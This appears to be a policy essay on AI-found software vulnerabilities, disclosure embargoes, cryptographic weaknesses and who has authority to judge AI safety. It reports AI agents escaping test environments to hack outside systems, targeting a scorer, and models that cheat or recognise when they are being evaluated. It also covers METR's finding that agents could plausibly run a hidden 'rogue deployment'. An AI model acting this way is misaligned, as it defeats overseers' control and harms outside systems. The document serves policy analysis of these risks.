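The case for giving defenders a head start depends on their using it to fix flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of the ledger by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them.

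The ledger probably makes the programme look somewhat worse than it is. Some of the reports were presumably recent, some may have been duplicates or minor problems, and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. The ledger also can't show how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. But slow record-keeping alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

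Maintainers are short of time. Between 1 July and late October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, about seven for every published flaw. A person has to make the final decision on each report.

OpenAI and Trail of Bits started a programme in June to deal with this. OpenAI concedes in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that "discovery alone does not protect users" and says that security engineers will review findings before maintainers see them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week across 19 projects, along with 64 pull requests (proposed code changes). A proposed change is more useful to a busy maintainer than a bug report, but someone still has to check that it doesn't break anything.

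AI is also getting better at writing the fixes. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a system that validated 948 flaws in Linux and generated patches for them at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Each flaw let somebody with limited access to a computer take full control of it. Finding a flaw and drafting a patch at that price costs much less than a serious break-in. But an attacker could use a similar system to find flaws without patching them.

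The slow pace of repair is a problem for both sides. People who favour restriction can point out that a wide release would let attackers look for thousands of unfixed flaws. People who favour access can reply that the few approved users aren't getting the flaws fixed either, and that maintainers need these tools and the money to use them. Both are right, which suggests that paying for repairs would do more good than changing the list of approved users.

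### How the PHP embargo broke

The PHP flaws show how coordinated disclosure works under pressure. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one of the two flaws in 2024. The security team considered several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software, and the team couldn't reach the consensus it needed to choose one. Nobody had found a way to exploit the flaw, so other work seemed more urgent. The foundation now calls the delay a "structural failure."

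On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz reported more ways to exploit it on 24 August. Fixing it became the foundation's top security priority. Earlier in the year, PHP had been scanned for the foundation with Claude Mythos, a restricted model. The foundation doesn't say whether that scan detected the problem, but it evidently wasn't enough to get the problem fixed.

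The embargo held for ten weeks. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user later admitted breaking the embargo by accident, unaware of any restrictions. The security team announced that the fixes would come out at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, or earlier if details became public or there was evidence of attacks.

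Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, shipped the fixes hours early, and the PHP Foundation accused it of breaking the embargo, as Gooding (2026) reported in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised for adding to the maintainers' stress but said that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports didn't hold up and that Lorenc had made the wrong decision.

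Lorenc's principle is sound, since keeping a flaw secret does little good once attackers know about it. But the attempt that Amazon recorded before the release is not evidence of widespread attacks, and shipping the fix early protected Chainguard's customers but put everyone still waiting for it at greater risk. The maintainers had also said they would release early if the evidence called for it, so the decision should have been theirs. OpenAI drew a similar lesson. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the company's new five-stage plan for handling such flaws, in which maintainers decide who learns about them first.

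Chainguard was also the team that rediscovered the flaw in one night, and Lorenc's account of how it did so, which Mowshowitz quotes in full, is more worrying. One of the original researchers had told Chainguard only that something was coming up in PHP, and Chainguard told the model just to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP." This suggests that a vague hint may be enough for someone with a capable model to break an embargo.

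Even without hints, an embargo becomes less secure as more people can find the same flaw. If *n* other teams are looking, each with an independent chance *q* of finding it in a given week, the chance that nobody finds it in *t* weeks is (1 − *q*)^(*nt*). With 20 teams and a ten-week embargo, the flaw stays secret about 82 percent of the time if *q* is 0.1 percent, but only about 13 percent of the time if *q* is 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but as models improve, maintainers will probably need much shorter embargoes while also having more reports to handle.

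### What more than 100 organisations agreed on

On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of others published an open letter on cyber defence. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reported that the letter had more than 100 signatories. According to TechInformed, the list later grew to more than 150 and included major banks, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Hugging Face.

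OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. Its signatories want to "empower more defenders with cyber-capable AI," starting with essential services such as hospitals and water utilities. They ask governments to speed up trusted access programmes, and AI companies to provide funding and practical help as well as models. They also endorse private disclosure and verified fixes, the core of coordinated disclosure.

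The signatories do agree on a middle course between giving everybody the strongest hacking models and reserving them for a handful of partners. But the letter leaves open who counts as a defender, how quickly a company under attack should get access, and who decides when the AI company and the applicant disagree. The letter was also easy for many signatories to support because they sell AI models or security services.

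### The cryptography findings

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

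In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published details of two cryptographic attacks that it found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publishing the details let other cryptographers check the work, and it endangered nobody because neither attack affected any system in use.

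The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now, and a patch can't fix them. Organisations have to replace the affected algorithms with newer standards, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to replace theirs and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many organisations will be slower. The embargo for PHP broke after ten weeks, and one that protected all of these organisations might have to last for years.

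Withholding the names of the algorithms looks sensible after PHP, since a narrower hint would give other researchers a better idea of where to look. But the companies couldn't stay completely silent, because nobody would hurry to replace cryptography that seemed to be working. They also say that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, an argument they credit to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Most security researchers would agree, and most safety researchers would approve of the safeguards the companies are adding to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks.

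Because of the secrecy, outside cryptographers can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Still, security people have reason to be wary of secrets that only governments and a few companies share. WannaCry, for example, spread using an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and kept for its own use until somebody leaked it.

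### What open-weight models change

These restrictions apply only to models that a company keeps on its own machines. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards and run it without being watched. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose publishers advertised them as free of guardrails. People downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. Most of those people probably weren't criminals, and many of the models may be poor at hacking, but unrestricted models are easy to find.

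In a July draft, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. He estimates that the best Chinese models, which are open, are roughly six months to a year behind the best closed ones. He considers safeguards on commercial models modestly effective and would focus on limiting the damage from misuse.

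This weakens both the case for restriction and the complaint that restriction leaves defenders helpless. In the calculation about filters, *H* and *B* measure how much better the commercial model is than the next-best tool. If open models become nearly as good, both shrink, because attackers and defenders can use those models instead, and the dispute over restriction matters less.

They may not shrink equally, though. A criminal can use any model that works, while a hospital may lack the staff to run one or have rules against Chinese software. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that Hugging Face tried American models first. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese models in July. Such a ban would take away the defenders' alternative while doing little to stop criminals from using the same models. The argument for giving verified defenders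 looser limits is therefore stronger where good open models exist.

Restricting a model is most useful for abilities that open models don't have yet, and only until they catch up. If maintainers fixed 217 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger in roughly the first seven months of Glasswing, they fixed about 31 a month. At that rate, the remaining 4,866 would take about 13 years. Maintainers can fix the most dangerous flaws first, and the rate should rise as AI writes more of the patches, but it would have to rise more than tenfold for them to finish within a year.

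## Who decides whether an AI model is safe?

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release and which defenders may use their strongest hacking models. Outsiders test models, investigate accidents and bring lawsuits, but none of them has both a developer's knowledge of a model and the power to keep it off the market.

### The judges and their powers

| Judge | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to stop a release |
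|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Everything, including training | Deep on models, uneven on security | None, since they profit from releases | Complete |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR | What the developer allows | What models can do and how they behave | Partial, since developers can withdraw access | None, but they can publish |
| Security firms, such as CrowdStrike | What a client allows, often after an incident | Intrusions, networks and evidence, but rarely models' aims | Partial, since clients pay them | None |
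| Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute | Mostly voluntary, sometimes before release | Both models and hacking | Free of company money, but answerable to ministers | None of their own |
| Regulators, such as the European Commission | They can demand it | Law, with technical staff | High, apart from political pressure | They can restrict sales |
| Courts | What the parties produce as evidence | Expert witnesses | High | They can order a company to stop, usually after harm |

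Outside the companies, the people who know most about a model usually have the least power over it. Between March and June, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The July break-in made that conclusion look sound, but METR could only publish it.

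California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, leaves most of the judgement to developers. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), a critical essay, explains that developers write their own safety standards and may change them, as long as they act in good faith and are open about their approach. Campaigners accuse OpenAI of breaking its own standard when it released 5.3 Codex, a coding model. Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI thought the company was "just testing the law." A law like this gives companies a reason to promise little, because it is easier to catch a company breaking its standard if the standard promises a lot.

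The US government can interfere with a model or a company without any published safety standard. In February, according to Dispatches, it declared Anthropic a supply-chain threat and banned it from government contracts because the company would not let officials use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was mostly about how the government could use the models, rather than whether they were safe. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 for weeks.

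### The Senate briefing

On 16 September, the physicist Max Tegmark, METR's Ajeya Cotra, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, briefed US senators on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had maybe a year to act.

Lee objected that none of the three had spent a career in cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. He wants safety researchers and security practitioners to be part of the same discussion, so he wasn't asking the senators to exclude the three. He admits that people in his own field explain their work badly, and he credits Anthropic with having real offensive security people on its red team, which attacks the company's models to find weaknesses.

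Lee has a good case, because incident responders do many of the things Congress could require as part of their job. Congress could specify how soon a company must report an escape, who preserves the logs, and who may stop a test in the middle of the night. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged who could stop a test, and a veteran responder could have explained to the senators why that mistake is common.

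Safety researchers can answer that security firms don't study what models are trying to do. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, but METR and Redwood Research worked out that the agents were mainly targeting the scorer. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra's job at METR is threat modelling for loss of control, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. Threat modelling is a security technique, but few security firms apply it to loss of control.

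Security expertise didn't prevent the incidents at Anthropic either. The AI security company Irregular had built the exercises in which Claude models reached real systems. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges faults in its set-up and writes that the models mainly believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic gave much the same explanation in July, but its own alignment research later showed that this was too simple.

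Judging a risky test of AI agents takes expertise in both alignment and security. Alignment researchers can estimate how likely the agents are to try to escape, and security testers can estimate how likely the controls are to fail. A panel drawn from only one field would have to guess one of these estimates.

### Less time to test

Even the right experts need time to test a model. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now had days instead of weeks before a release. They often share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap.

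Short tests tend to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of every 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At 200 runs a day, that takes 15 days. A tester with only three days can do 600 runs and will probably not see it. If the developer then launches tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in July, dozens of them would do the dangerous thing.

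That calculation is generous because it assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognize when someone is evaluating them.

Good hacking tests have also become expensive. A developer asked Chris Canal's company, EquiStamp, to build a harder test in which models must exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Canal said he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier company told him not to worry because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, a reply likely to alarm security engineers.

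Chan says the tests are short and access is limited because companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator that depends on a company's permission can't easily refuse a three-day test. Evaluators don't necessarily soften their findings as a result. METR's account of the July attack, for example, was unflattering.

The timing of evaluations may be wrong, as well as their length. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a smart misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests. An evaluation just before release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, and most of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

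### The intrusions at METR

Evaluators hold things worth stealing, and on 31 August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. People were behind both.

In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine that was accessible from the internet through a login page. AI had written much of the software, and a flaw silently disabled the login. An attacker found the machine and asked an agent on it for its access key. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of public AI models. METR was slow to notice because it often runs huge tests and received no bill, since the models' developer had given it free credits.

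In May, attackers made heavy use of AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. They may have wanted access to frontier models. METR had also accidentally left unpublished data accessible, including some sensitive model output. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that the attackers never discovered it and that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

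Lee could fairly point out that the first incident involved an exposed machine, an unsecured credential and a signal nobody acted on, much like the failures at OpenAI. METR has since hired a security lead and bought more help from the security firm Calif. Its initial scan found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders during its own tests.

The incidents also complicate the case for letting more outsiders evaluate unreleased models, because attackers could steal access from any evaluator who has it. A small nonprofit may be excellent at studying models' aims but also be the easiest target for someone trying to steal a frontier company's secrets.

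METR showed its post to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes after their feedback. This is a normal courtesy when partners' secrets are involved, but it is also a sign that METR depends on those partners.

### Who gains from which answer

Each side accuses the other of having a financial interest in its conclusions, and each has a point.

Critics say that AI companies profit from fear. Warnings can serve as advertising, and strict rules can burden large companies less than their smaller rivals. But OpenAI's disclosures also led to a lawsuit against it, and the company held back its Astra model and paused some internal uses of the model, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers.

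Safety advocates can correctly reply that security vendors sell the remedy they recommend. Incidents also bring vendors business. For example, OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, and METR bought more of Calif's time. But a vendor that wanted to frighten customers could sell just as much by agreeing that rogue AI is about to take over the internet. And two of the most useful remedies for the July attack, stopping the run in June and disconnecting the test, didn't require buying a product.

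A third charge concerns the backlash against safety advocates after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. All nine spiked immediately after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups linked to the AI industry, such as Leading the Future.

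This is decent evidence that people with money in AI amplified the backlash, but weaker evidence that they organised it. Johnston searched for accounts pushing these arguments, so his sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from industry. Unprompted anger would also produce a spike after a post with 173 million views. He found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who consider AI fears hype. None of the groups he names is a security company, so the backlash shouldn't count against people like Lee or Guerrero-Saade, who were making a different argument.

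Johnston concedes that safety groups are well funded too. Before joining METR, Cotra led the technical AI safety programme at the funder now called Coefficient Giving. It would be awkward for an organisation whose donors fear extinction to conclude that the danger was small, or for a security firm to conclude that security can't help.

Lee judges sincerity by whether people are cashing out their retirement savings, and he thinks nobody is. Nate Soares comes close. Gioino reported that he hasn't added to his savings in a decade. But this isn't a good test, because someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years would still probably expect to need a pension.

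### The American order and its secret framework

President Trump signed the main US rules on 2 June. He had planned to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a review in roughly these steps:

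1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered."
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those early partners together.

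Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. The order calls almost entirely for security expertise. It would cover an obedient model that is very good at hacking, but might not cover a moderately good hacker that ignores its limits. The access period depends on a planned release, so it would probably not have applied to OpenAI's prototype.

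The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials privately briefed the major AI companies on 4 August. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left out open-source developers, although WIRED reported that the White House planned to extend the framework to open models once they reached the frontier.

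People on the left and right have asked for the White House's framework for testing AI models to be published. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still not public. Five days later, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, by the AI critic Marcus (2026), described 132 pages of records that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had obtained by suing, which revealed almost nothing. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

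Some secrecy makes sense, because if the hacking test were public, developers could train for it and foreign governments could learn what worries the NSA. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the procedure, including who decides, by when, and how a developer can object. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence over "institutional faith," but outsiders currently have no such evidence.

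The Center for AI Safety also doubts that the framework will stay voluntary in practice, because the government has already used export controls and the supply-chain designation. A company can't be sure what will happen if it declines a review.

### Bills in Congress

After the break-ins, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down a covered system. Maintaining that ability is a sensible job for security engineers, but OpenAI could already have stopped its test in June, and its staff had no rule telling them to do so.

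Anthropic has circulated a broader bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that, under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

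If evaluators didn't need licences, new ones could start work quickly, and the government couldn't exclude critics by refusing to license them. But nothing would guarantee that an evaluator understood alignment or could protect a model from thieves, and a developer could look for a lenient one. A licence that set minimum standards for alignment expertise and security would have been useful to METR before March.

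The court test would favour security experts, who can show a judge a working attack. Alignment researchers mostly offer probabilities, and a danger they expect next year may not count as imminent. The government could therefore have trouble using this bill to block a model over the risks that most worry the safety community.

### California's suit and Europe's investigations

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, OpenAI had not disclosed about two-thirds of the incidents,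 though some of those may be minor.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges in the complaint that the company responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had found.

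Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. His argument needs experts from both fields. Security experts can testify that the test environment had many vulnerabilities. Safety researchers can testify that OpenAI knew its models might deceive people and cause damage to finish a task, which makes those vulnerabilities harder to excuse and strengthens the case for negligence.

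The penalties could be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the outside investigators' AI model use over six days. A different way of counting violations might produce a much larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

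The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Those are mostly questions for security engineers, but the Commission also needs people who can study how a model behaves, because it has the power to evaluate models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the companies' own tests. If they are right, the regulator with the clearest power to keep a model off the market has no authority over the testing stage, when the 2026 break-ins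 happened.

### The Manchester Compact and evaluators inside the companies

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek this "Manchester Compact," which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Security experts have practised disclosure for decades, but independent checks on whether people can keep control would also need alignment researchers. The compact is still only a proposal, and Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, so for now the AI Security Institute will keep testing models without the legal power to stop one.

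Efforts to place outside evaluators inside the companies are further along. According to Amodei, the outside team he promised had started work at Anthropic by November. This arrangement addresses several of the complaints that testers made to Axios in July. The team doesn't have to fit its work into the last three days before a release, and it can watch training and internal tests, where Hobbhahn expects the harm to begin.

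The job mainly requires safety expertise, but the team would be stronger with an incident responder, who would know what to look for in an alarm or an access log. A bank supervisor who finds a problem can take it back to an authority with legal power over the bank, but METR's staff have no such authority behind them. If they had been at OpenAI on 27 June and had understood the alarm, they could have argued for stopping the test, but OpenAI would still have made the decision.
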